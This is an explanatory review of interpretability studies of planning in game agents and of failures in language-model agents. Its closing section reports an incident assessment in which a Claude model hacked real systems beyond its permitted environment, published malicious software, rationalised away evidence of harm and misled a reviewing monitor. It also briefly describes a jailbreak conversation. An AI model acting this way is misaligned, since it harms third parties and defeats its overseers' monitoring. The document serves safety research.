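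Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have cheese-tracking mechanisms outside these channels. Steering the network by subtracting the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding that difference had no effect. A similar direction for the top-right corner worked when added but not when subtracted. The channels show where the network stores a goal and give some control over it, but moving the cheese is a better way to find out where the agent will go.

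### Planned moves in Sokoban

Sokoban requires more foresight than a maze. The player must push four boxes onto four targets and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) both study agents with a design called DRC. The network has three layers of 32 channels each, and each channel has one number for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and it carries its activations over to the next move. The agents learned from reward alone, without a model of the game or a built-in search procedure.

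Their behaviour already suggested planning. Taufeeque and colleagues report that agents of this design solve 4.7 per cent more levels if they process the opening position ten times before moving. But the extra time could have helped in other ways, so Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether the network contained a plan.

The researchers defined two properties of each square: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. To get the labels, they let the agent finish the level and recorded what it did. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the 32 activations at that square in one layer, which takes only 160 weights. It did far better than a probe that received the board instead. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations made little difference, so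 the network stores the plan for a square at that square.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and longer routes replaced some that were blocked. When the researchers kept the agent still for five moves, the arrows matched its later behaviour increasingly well over the 15 extra passes.

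To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without steering, the agent chose the short route. The researchers then used the probe's directions to steer it, adding "never" at squares along the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

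| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe's directions | Agent's path: random directions | Box's route: probe's directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random directions varied widely from one set to the next, so the comparison is rough, especially for boxes in the first layer. The edit supplied only the first arrow of the long route, but in the examples the researchers show, the rest appeared in the agent's plan within four moves, so the agent evidently worked it out. The plans also became readable at about the point in training when extra thinking time began to help.

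### The planning algorithm in the weights

Bush and colleagues inferred a search from pictures of the plan as it developed. Taufeeque and colleagues instead looked for the search in the weights of a network trained for 2 billion steps. They inspected all 96 channels and found that many hold the plan directly, so it can be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later moves, which lets the network plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

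They classed 59 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous move lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of plan channels does not fully explain the difference.

Planning begins when the input layers activate these channels next to boxes and targets. Kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies at every square, then extend the routes. One kernel copies a value in "box right" to the next square on the right, and its mirror image extends a route backwards from a target. Other kernels pass a value from one direction's channel to another's, which makes the route turn. Their weights are smaller, so a route continues straight until something blocks it.

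Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other, so a small lead grows quickly. Suppose their values are 0.6 and 0.5, and every update doubles each value and subtracts the other. They become 0.7 and 0.4, then 1.0 and 0.1. In a level with two equally good routes, the researchers removed the kernels that connect the two directions, and both routes stayed active.

The network also backtracks. Walls produce negative values in the plan channels, and the kernels that extend a route carry these values back along it. This erases the last few steps and lets another route grow. When the researchers forced the values at one wall to be positive, the plan ran through the wall. In a test on 512 levels, the same edit prevented the erasure in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels have other uses,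 which may explain part of the gap.

Finally, a few channels pick out the planned move at the agent's own square and spread it over the whole board, and the last layers turn it into an action. Editing these channels produced the researchers' chosen action in about 99 per cent of 10,000 cases. Editing the channels for box movements worked in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for editing directions found by probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

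An account this detailed can predict behavior that records of play would not suggest. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, and it usually takes short routes, but nothing in the plan channels counts steps. According to the account, a short route normally wins because its two ends meet sooner. The researchers tested this by writing two partial routes into the network's starting state, one of 13 steps and one of 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. On ordinary levels, preferring the shorter route and preferring the route that connects first rarely lead to different choices.

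The researchers also used the account to fix a failure on boards larger than the 10-by-10 ones in training. There the plan faded before it reached the target. If each copy kept 90 per cent of a value, for instance, only 12 per cent would remain after 20 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would turn the 0.9 into 1.08, and the value would no longer fade. The real network solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 before this change and up to 25 by 25 after it. Larger factors could trap the plan in a loop. (The network's last layers accept only boards of the original size, so on larger boards the researchers used a probe to read off the next action.)

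Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The evidence that it searches is strong. Its goal is fairly simple to identify because targets directly start the backward routes, but this may be harder in an agent whose goals have no fixed place on a board.

Four more networks trained from different random starting points have similar channels and kernels. But 21 of the original network's channels have no clear meaning. The account does not explain how the agent decides to leave one box half-pushed, work on another and come back. It also does not explain why moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes makes it choose a different plan that is no better.

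### Later moves on the chessboard

A chess player can find the same sacrifice by working out what follows or by recognising a pattern that often wins. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish between these methods in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. The full engine searches through possible continuations, but they studied only its network, which chooses a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

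They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White mates with a rook on h4. The mate is the third move, counting both players' moves. For each puzzle, they found a small change to the board that greatly affected the stronger network's choice but had little effect on the weaker one's. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time.

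In layer 10, doing this at the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55. So the network's choice of first move depends on information at the square where a move lands two moves later.

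One attention head in layer 12 carries this information from the third move's square to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues set that one attention weight, out of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Other heads attend to squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away. Blocking the heads that match the third move's piece from carrying information away from that move's square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles. A probe could read the third move's square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent in a network with random weights.

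These results show that look-ahead contributes to some choices, but not how the network calculates it. The researchers picked puzzles likely to require look-ahead and followed only one line of play. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh also influence the choice, though this depends heavily on which moves share a square. The head in layer 12 was very important for one pattern of captures and much less so for others. In puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the squares used by one line often made the network choose the other, so it seems to consider more than one continuation.

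Finding look-ahead in the network is not enough to predict its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to read a choice of move from every layer of the same network. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the look-ahead tests on them. The future moves still influenced the log odds, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate of the outcome was more favourable after the correct move than after the one it chose.

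Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the network had learned to favour safe moves. They used ordinary games, not puzzles, to compute a steering direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. Applying it shortly before the end of the network recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more and lost 129.

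This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures. But besides restoring forgotten answers, the steering also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, which might be expected of bolder play on puzzles that reward it. The late layers also improve play overall. The full network has an Elo rating of 2,268, while the choices read from the layer before last rate only 1,670. The researchers do not know how the network implements its preference for safety.

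### What made these agents easier to trace

Much of this progress depended on the layout of the networks. In the maze, Sokoban and chess networks, each position in a layer usually corresponds to a square on the board, so researchers could guess what a number there meant by comparing it with the board. Taufeeque and colleagues still had to correct for channels that were a few squares out of line. Researchers have no board to compare with when they look for a language model's representation that a file is out of date.

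The games also supplied matched inputs and correct answers. Researchers could move a piece of cheese and leave everything else unchanged, or reflect and rotate 25 handmade Sokoban levels to get 200. The future moves for a probe to predict came from playing the level to the end or from a database of solved chess puzzles. To check whether the training target explained the forgotten solutions, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produced Leela's training data. The search put 93.1 per cent of its weight on the correct moves, so the fault was in the network rather than its training target.

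Researchers designed some of the networks to be easier to interpret. Hilton and colleagues used fewer convolutional layers than usual, which gathered most of the recognisable objects into one layer. They found the other layers much harder to interpret. They also tried generating images to activate a chosen feature, but this method, which works on photograph classifiers, produced only clouds of colour.

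Small networks are easier to trace, but the explanations can still be incomplete. The Sokoban explanation covers most steps from the board to the action. The maze study found a goal but not the computation that weighs it against the corner. Maia-3, a chess network, has only 5 million parameters, but *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes a study of just one of its attention heads, which suppresses aimless knight moves.

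## How far can tracing explain a language-model agent over many steps?

Suppose the office agent searches the web, reads a page about another company's holidays and writes in its notes that the office closes on 24 December. Seven steps later, it emails that date to the staff. A trace of the email would show no error, because the network copied the date correctly from the notes. The mistake happened earlier, when the agent mistook the other company's page for its own company's.

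Aghzal and colleagues distinguish surface-level failures from trajectory-level failures. A surface-level failure, such as a missing closing bracket in a command, is visible in the output and usually comes from a single pass through the network. In a trajectory-level failure, the plan is wrong even though every action can be well formed. In one of their examples, an agent that has to find a footballer's statistics on espn.com goes to Wikipedia instead.

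A language-model agent's prompt usually grows with every step, and the model itself writes much of the new text. Game-playing agents also change their own inputs, but a chessboard stays the same size. The environment can change as well. If someone redesigns a website overnight, the computation that led to the right page yesterday may lead to an error today, and the activations won't show why.

The amount of computation behind each action also makes it hard to find where the agent made a choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) analyses 95 runs of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The runs contain 1,276 decisions and about 2.4 million tokens of reasoning. The median decision took 1,480 tokens of reasoning and the longest took 9,733. To find out when the model came to prefer an action, the researchers cut its reasoning short at up to 80 points per decision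 and had it choose an action at each point.

### A web agent that invents buttons

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), Aghzal, Geva and colleagues applied most of the standard methods to one failure of a realistic agent. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on live websites for up to ten actions per task. Each prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three earlier steps, a list of available actions, and an instruction in capitals not to choose anything outside the list. The model wrote one sentence of reasoning and then an action containing a selector (code that identifies an element of the page).

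In 300 episodes the agent produced 2,071 actions, and 32.6 per cent of them named page elements that did not exist. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax, it tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword". The page had no such box, and the agent should have clicked a link labelled "Shop". Most of the invented elements had similar names, such as "Search", "Explore" and "Find", and would have been sensible choices on another website.

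The logit lens showed such words ranking highest from about layer 21 of 28. At layer 24 the top word was often the Chinese for "search", which the English word replaced in later layers, so the model had apparently selected the search action before the word for it.

To find out how early they could predict the error, the researchers trained linear probes to separate invented actions from valid ones, using different episodes for training and testing. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe at layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.80. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen invented action than to a randomly chosen valid one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

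So the activations contain a warning before the agent acts. But the text of the prompt may contain it too, since an agent might be expected to invent a search box on a page that lacks one. Comparison with a classifier that reads only the prompt would show how much the activations add.

The researchers then used the probes for steering. They added a multiple α of the direction

v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖

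to the activations, where w contains the probe's weights and σ the standard deviation of each entry of the activation vector. The minus sign makes v point towards valid actions. They also tried making selected attention heads stronger and feed-forward layers weaker. These are the best results for each kind of change:

| Change to the network | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
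| Steering at the end of the prompt, layer 18 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Steering at the start of the selector, layer 17 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Steering at the start of the selector's value, layer 18 | 46.3% | 10.1% |
| Tripling all heads in layer 22 and halving feed-forward layers 22 to 24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |

If the best steering rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6 to about 9.5 per cent. However, the percentages for fixed actions are all multiples of 1/41, so the steering test apparently included only 41 invented actions, of which 35 became valid. An action counted as fixed if the agent named an element on the list, even if that did not help with the task. Steering gave the result in the table with the strength, α, set to 40, but at 80 it fixed no invented actions and broke 96.9 per cent of valid ones.

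Steering worked best after the model had written its sentence of reasoning. The probe could already predict errors at the end of the prompt, but steering at that point fixed fewer than half of the errors.

Aghzal and colleagues take the weak results of editing components as evidence that the computation is spread across the network. Amplifying one feed-forward layer tenfold, or adding noise to one attention head, usually had little effect on valid actions. The errors these changes did cause were of a different kind. For example, amplifying layer 15 turned one valid selector into the gibberish "VAR-1000000000…" rather than a plausible name for a missing button. These results support their view, but scaling a component changes everything it contributes, whereas the steering direction had been trained to fit this particular failure. The edits could therefore have missed a small mechanism shared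 among a few components.

### Why did it look for a search box?

The researchers used a form of activation patching to find out which part of the prompt led the model to write "Search". They added random noise to the model's representation of one part of the prompt, then restored the original activations at one layer and position at a time. The average probability of "Search" was 0.33 with noise on the action list, compared with 0.67 with noise on the task description and 0.68 with noise on the start of the selector.

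Restoring the residual stream at layer 27, the last layer, recovered 0.36 of the probability lost to noise on the list. The stream there holds nearly the finished prediction, so this result mostly confirms how much damage the noise had done. Restoring an attention output recovered at most 0.08, and restoring a feed-forward output recovered at most 0.07.

The action list therefore influenced the choice of an action that wasn't on it, but the experiment does not show which property of the list mattered. The model might search when no link resembles the task, when the list is long, or when a few familiar words appear together. Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" in the earlier landmark example changes one known fact, but a list of web elements has no such obvious replacement.

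The source of a valid action also varied. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same selector value earlier in the run. In those steps, adding noise to the action list did not change the agent's choice, because it could recover the value from its history. When the list was the only source, the noise changed the choice. Averaging the results over all valid steps would therefore misrepresent both kinds of step.

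Ordinary activation patching needs two nearly identical prompts that lead to different actions. The researchers tried to create such pairs by deleting the valid action the agent had chosen and running the agent again. It invented an element in only 38 per cent of cases and picked another valid action in the rest. One step later, the agent chose the same action in both runs only 28.1 per cent of the time. The word overlap between the two runs' pages (shared words divided by all words on either page) had fallen from 1 to 0.52.

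This rules out a simple comparison of later steps, but I think the first step may still be usable. In 38 per cent of cases, one deletion turned a valid action into an invented one, and these cases are close to what patching requires. But they are a selected group, and the deletion shifts the positions of later tokens, so an explanation based on them might not cover the other errors.

The steering direction also depended partly on the prompt's format. The researchers replaced the action list, written in a data format called JSON, with a numbered list and asked for replies in the new format, keeping the tasks and selectors the same. The share of errors that steering fixed fell from 85.4 to 58.1 per cent, and the probes became much less accurate. Anyone who deployed this monitor would need to test it again after even a cosmetic change to the harness.

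A sparse autoencoder that others had trained on the same model did not help either. The ten features that differed most between invented and valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that autoencoders trained on ordinary text lack features for concepts such as tracking a goal. They examined only one autoencoder, at the last layer, so the result is weak evidence about whether such features exist elsewhere in the network.

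### Predicting, preventing and explaining

The web agent's errors were fairly predictable and often preventable, but their cause remained largely unknown. An intervention that prevents an error has to change the action without doing too much other damage, but researchers can't explain the error unless they can predict which changes to the page would avoid it.

A probe can predict a behavioural trait well without providing a direction that steers the model. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compares probes for two behavioural traits, with R² (the share of variation a probe accounts for) of 0.795 and 0.792. Steering with the first probe's direction had no effect, while steering with the second's changed the model's behaviour.

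In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) studied how to predict whether an agent needs a tool at a given step, in a setting close to the office example. They took multi-step runs from a function-calling dataset and cut each one off just before an action. They averaged the activations of GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B over the last 32 tokens, converted them into sparse-autoencoder features and trained two linear probes. One predicted whether the next step required a tool, and the other predicted whether a tool call was low, medium or high risk.

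| Probe and model | Sparse-autoencoder features | Raw activations | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, GPT-OSS | 75.3% | 81.8% | 51.5% |
| Tool needed, Gemma | 71.4% | 81.0% | 50.9% |
| Risk, GPT-OSS | 90.3% | 94.0% | 88.8% |
| Risk, Gemma | 88.5% | 96.3% | 86.7% |

The last column is calculated from the number of examples in the tests of the autoencoder probes. The probes for whether a tool was needed were clearly informative. With sparse-autoencoder features, the risk probes barely beat calling everything low-risk, although they look more accurate than the tool probes. Still, the GPT-OSS risk probe identified 49 of 69 high-risk calls, while always answering "low" would miss all of them.

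The labels came from the dataset's reference actions, so the main probe predicts what the agent should do, which is not always what it does. When the researchers replayed 760 episodes, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2 per cent of steps that required one. The probe flagged about 75 per cent of these 343 omissions. That could be useful in practice, but on the main test set the probe also gave a false alarm in 23 per cent of steps that needed no tool.

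The probe detected 74 per cent of all steps that needed a tool, almost the same as its rate for steps where the model omitted a needed call. It may have learned to recognise requests that usually need tools, whether or not the model was about to call one. Its detection of omissions therefore does not establish that the model internally represented the need for a tool but failed to act on it.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses labels more closely tied to the model being studied. The researchers had each model attempt tasks without tools and labeled a tool as necessary for the tasks the model failed. Probes trained on 900 tasks predicted these labels from the model's activations before it replied, with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. The activations therefore contained information about whether a model needed a tool, but this does not show that the model uses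 that information when deciding whether to call one.

Tatsat and Shater prefer the less accurate autoencoder probes because an auditor can inspect the features behind a warning. Some of the features that best predicted whether a tool was needed had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which describe the request better than they describe a decision. Removing the ten highest-ranked features reversed the GPT-OSS probe's answer in 4 of 10 test steps. The researchers point out that this shows the probe's reliance on those features, not the model's.

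### Following success and failure through a run

The tool-choice probes treat each step as a separate example. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) instead tried to identify when a run starts going wrong. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two text-based simulations. In ScienceWorld, the agent carries out school-science experiments, and in ALFWorld, it does household chores.

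A run's final score doesn't show which steps were good, so the researchers restarted the agent several times from each step, let it finish and averaged the final scores. This average, r, estimates how promising the situation was at that point. They then used conformal prediction to turn r into a label. This statistical method compares a new case with a reference set and limits the rate of certain errors.

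Suppose the reference set contains 99 successful and 99 failing steps, and a new step has a score of r = 0.7. If 30 of the successful steps score 0.7 or lower, the new step's p-value for success is (30 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.31. If only 4 of the failing steps score 0.7 or higher, its p-value for failure is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the step looks typical of successes and not of failures, so it is labeled "success". If 15 failing steps had scored 0.7 or higher, the p-value for failure would be 0.16, which is also above the threshold, and the step would get no label.

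The method caps the chance of labelling a failing step as a success at 10 per cent, and the chance of the reverse error at the same level. This guarantee assumes that new steps come from the same distribution as the reference steps. It covers the labels, not the probes that the researchers then trained on them.

The probes identified the label from activations with 83 to 100 per cent accuracy on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task, and 73 to 100 per cent on unfamiliar kinds, apart from one result of 50 per cent. In ALFWorld, accuracy was 60 to 95 per cent. All the ALFWorld results are multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests about 20 test cases at each step. Leaving ambiguous steps unlabelled makes the task easier. The probes may also be detecting visible signs of trouble in the transcript, such as repeated failed commands.

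Steering the ScienceWorld agent once, at its third step, improved its performance by 1.1 per cent. Choosing the best of several attempts improved it by 2.8 per cent, and two forms of further training improved it by 4.2 and 6.8 per cent. Those methods need more computation, but by comparison the probes gave little control over the agent, even though they were often nearly perfect on their own test.

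An agent may also settle on a course of action early, before there is any success or failure to detect. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions, with a search tool available. They measured how similar the model's activations were at step 4 across the ten runs of each question. When the activations were more similar, the number of steps tended to vary less between runs (a correlation of −0.35).

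The similarity of the text the agent retrieved predicted the variation between runs better than the activations did, with a correlation of −0.63. After the researchers controlled for this text, the activations had no detectable relationship with the variation. The activations were also about as similar for questions the agent consistently got wrong as for those it consistently got right. Runs that had read the same evidence tended to behave alike, which anyone could have found from the transcripts alone.

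### Averaging over a turn

Even if each step has readable features, a long run has too many of them. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reduce the number by training a sparse autoencoder on one average activation for each turn of a conversation:

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

where x₁ to xₙ are the residual-stream vectors at the turn's n tokens. Details specific to one word tend to disappear in the average, while a topic or tone that persists through the turn remains. In a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, with 128 active features at each of four layers, an attribution graph would start with 5,120 features instead of 128,000.

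The method can reveal properties that can't be found in any single word. When Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the features from an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic.

Der and colleagues compared ordinary and turn-averaged features on 2,000 turns, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. When the judge had to pick which of ten turns matched a list of features, it succeeded 95.0 per cent of the time with ordinary features, ranked by their highest activation in the turn, and 73.9 per cent with turn-averaged ones. But when it had to say which list described a turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged list 79.7 per cent of the time. Averaging helps to summarise a turn but loses detail that could be decisive for an agent.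 For example, if a direction has strength 10 at the one token that gives a file's date and 0 at the other 199 tokens of the turn, its average strength is only 0.05.

The longest case study was a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused dangerous requests, then complied and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges, and pruning reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. The researchers then picked out by hand a path from features for safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons in earlier turns, through one for attempts to override safety rules, to one for repetitive text. A graph of ordinary features led back to "chemical compound names" and "JSON" instead.

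The first path is not necessarily the true cause just because it makes a better story. The researchers tested their graphs by changing features in 300 shorter conversations of two, four or six turns. The strongest connections almost always had the predicted sign. Their predicted sizes matched the measured effects less well for turn-averaged features than for ordinary ones, and the match was worse in longer conversations. These were chatbot conversations, with no tools or changing environment.

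### Starting from the behaviour

Aghzal and colleagues propose combining analysis of whole runs with analysis of the model's internals. For the office agent, an investigator would first compare many runs to find the recurring mistake and the step where it begins. Qian and colleagues' method of attribution to parts of the transcript could suggest candidates for that step. The investigator would then study the activations at the step where the agent misread the page, not the step where it sent the email.

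Aghzal and colleagues argue for studying an agent's internals as well as its behaviour, because behavioural tests show when agents fail but not what computation is responsible, and can miss rare failures. If researchers knew how a model commits to a plan, they could monitor that mechanism before anything went wrong. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on finding such a mechanism, which their study did not do. In Anthropic's prompt-edit experiments, tools for reading activations did not improve predictions, which is another reason not to assume that studying internals will add anything to behavioural tests.

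Another objection is that better training will remove the failures. Aghzal and colleagues accept that it will reduce them, but argue that training on observed failures could damage a model's internal representations in ways that behavioural tests miss.

Finding the step where a run went wrong is already difficult. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave small language models transcripts of failed runs and asked for the earliest step responsible. On transcripts averaging 9 steps, Qwen 2.5 7B named the right step at most 14.3 per cent of the time with any of three kinds of prompt, while a probe of its activations found the right step 47.6 per cent of the time. On transcripts averaging 29 steps, the figures were at most 7.1 per cent with prompts and 28.6 per cent with the probe.

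The researchers conclude that the models hold information that is missing from their answers. However, the probes learned from labelled examples that the prompted models did not get, so the labels may explain part of the difference. More capable models also did better just by reading the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4 per cent of the shorter transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3 per cent of the longer ones.

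As in the earlier attribution of GPT-4.1's actions, the activations come from a model that reads the transcript afterwards, not from the agent that made the mistake. To check an explanation of the agent itself, researchers would need runs in which they already know what caused the failure. Aghzal and colleagues report that no such benchmark exists for agents. In their study, they had no record of which part of the prompt the web agent had relied on, so they had no correct answer to compare their explanations with.

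## When has looking inside changed the account of what an agent did?

Without runs whose cause is known, the most useful runs are those that investigators have examined by several methods, because one method's results can contradict another's. Several security incidents in 2026 provided such runs.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed and then got into a security company's live database.

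### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

Anthropic first reported three of these incidents on 30 July and described them as closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour. Mythos 5 had regularly called the internet a simulation in its chain of thought, and the company took this as evidence that the model believed it. On that account, the model attacked real systems by mistake, and clear signs that they were real should have stopped it.

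In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards calling the internet simulated, and that the model was reckless in pursuing its task. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said. The new assessment draws on a closer reading of the chain of thought, answers to follow-up questions, reruns from edited transcripts, and readings of the model's activations.

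The researchers first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real. They showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. It treated 72 per cent of the outputs as part of a simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27 per cent.

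These figures aren't fully comparable, because the copies had to answer a question the original was never asked. But silence explains only the 27 per cent. The original also had one good reason for doubt that the copies lacked, because its prompt said there was no internet access. Suppose it began with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each output was twice as likely if the internet was real as if it was simulated. Five independent outputs would multiply the odds for the real internet by 2⁵ = 32, making it the likelier explanation, and Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. The outputs are not strictly independent, because a perfect copy of the internet could explain them all, but a model that relied on such an unlikely idea had reason to test it. Anthropic found no systematic attempt to do so after the model reached the real internet.

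The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around the time it committed to publishing the software, the model acknowledged that they might in up to about 88 per cent of answers. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the software, around action 1,400. It rose again to about 40 per cent after the harness replaced the long transcript with a summary for the second time. The model's answers evidently depended on how its history was presented as well as on what had happened.

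The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not see, doing so in 27 per cent of answers compared with 13 per cent ordinarily. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of cases it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated, and in only 7 per cent did it stop or limit its actions. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent without any new evidence.

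The same reasoning also misled an automated monitor, a second language model that Anthropic used to review the transcript afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it concluded from the chain of thought that the environment was simulated. Without the chain of thought, it flagged about 50 per cent. In OpenAI's earlier experiments with a coding agent, by contrast, a monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning. Whether the reasoning helps a monitor evidently depends on whether the agent writes down its intention or an excuse.

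### Restarting the run from an edited transcript

Resampling means restarting a model from some point in a transcript, often after an edit, to see how often it acts the same way. For the office agent, an investigator would cut the transcript just before the web search and let the model continue 100 times. The investigator would then add a note saying that someone had updated holidays.txt this morning, and run the model another 100 times. If the agent searched in 60 of the first 100 runs and 58 of the second, the note made no detectable difference, since chance commonly produces gaps of about seven runs. A drop from 60 to 10 would clearly show that the note mattered.

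This is a behavioural method, because it needs only the transcript and a way to run the model. It also suits long runs better than activation patching, because it doesn't require two runs to stay aligned. For continuations of several turns, Anthropic had another Claude model write the tool outputs, so the reruns could not affect real systems.

Under the July explanation, an agent that sees stronger signs of a real system should become less willing to attack it. The researchers tested this by adding technical details that made the outputs look either more real or more artificial. They did this at action 58, when the model was still exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. At action 67, the real-looking details raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside its permitted environment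 in about 45 per cent of runs, whichever details it saw. At action 58, it did so in between 74 and 89 per cent of runs in every condition.

So Mythos 5 described the target differently but acted the same way. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it acted only because it was confident it was in a simulation. But any remaining chance of a simulation could still have been enough for it to proceed, so the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never published the software by its original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. It would go ahead despite a serious possibility that the host was real and stop only if it was certain, which is what Anthropic means by recklessness.

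Another edit added a reminder to interact only with the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55 per cent when one of its own turns followed the reminder, 45 per cent after two turns and 40 per cent after three. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity overrides the instruction.

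The same numbers may have a less dramatic explanation. If the researchers put the reminder before turns that the model had originally written without it, the edited transcript would show an agent that received the instruction and carried on as before. The model may continue the pattern because it takes this as a sign that the instruction does not apply. Inserting a few harmless turns after the reminder would help separate the two explanations. Under either one, though, the model's own past actions influence it more than they should.

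Resampling has a more general version of this problem, because the model starts from a transcript that already contains its earlier misbehaviour. The reruns therefore measure how readily it continues, and are weaker evidence of how it got there. The experiments also used language models to classify the results. Anthropic puts more trust in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, since a classifier that is slightly too strict or lenient will affect both conditions.

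### What the activations added

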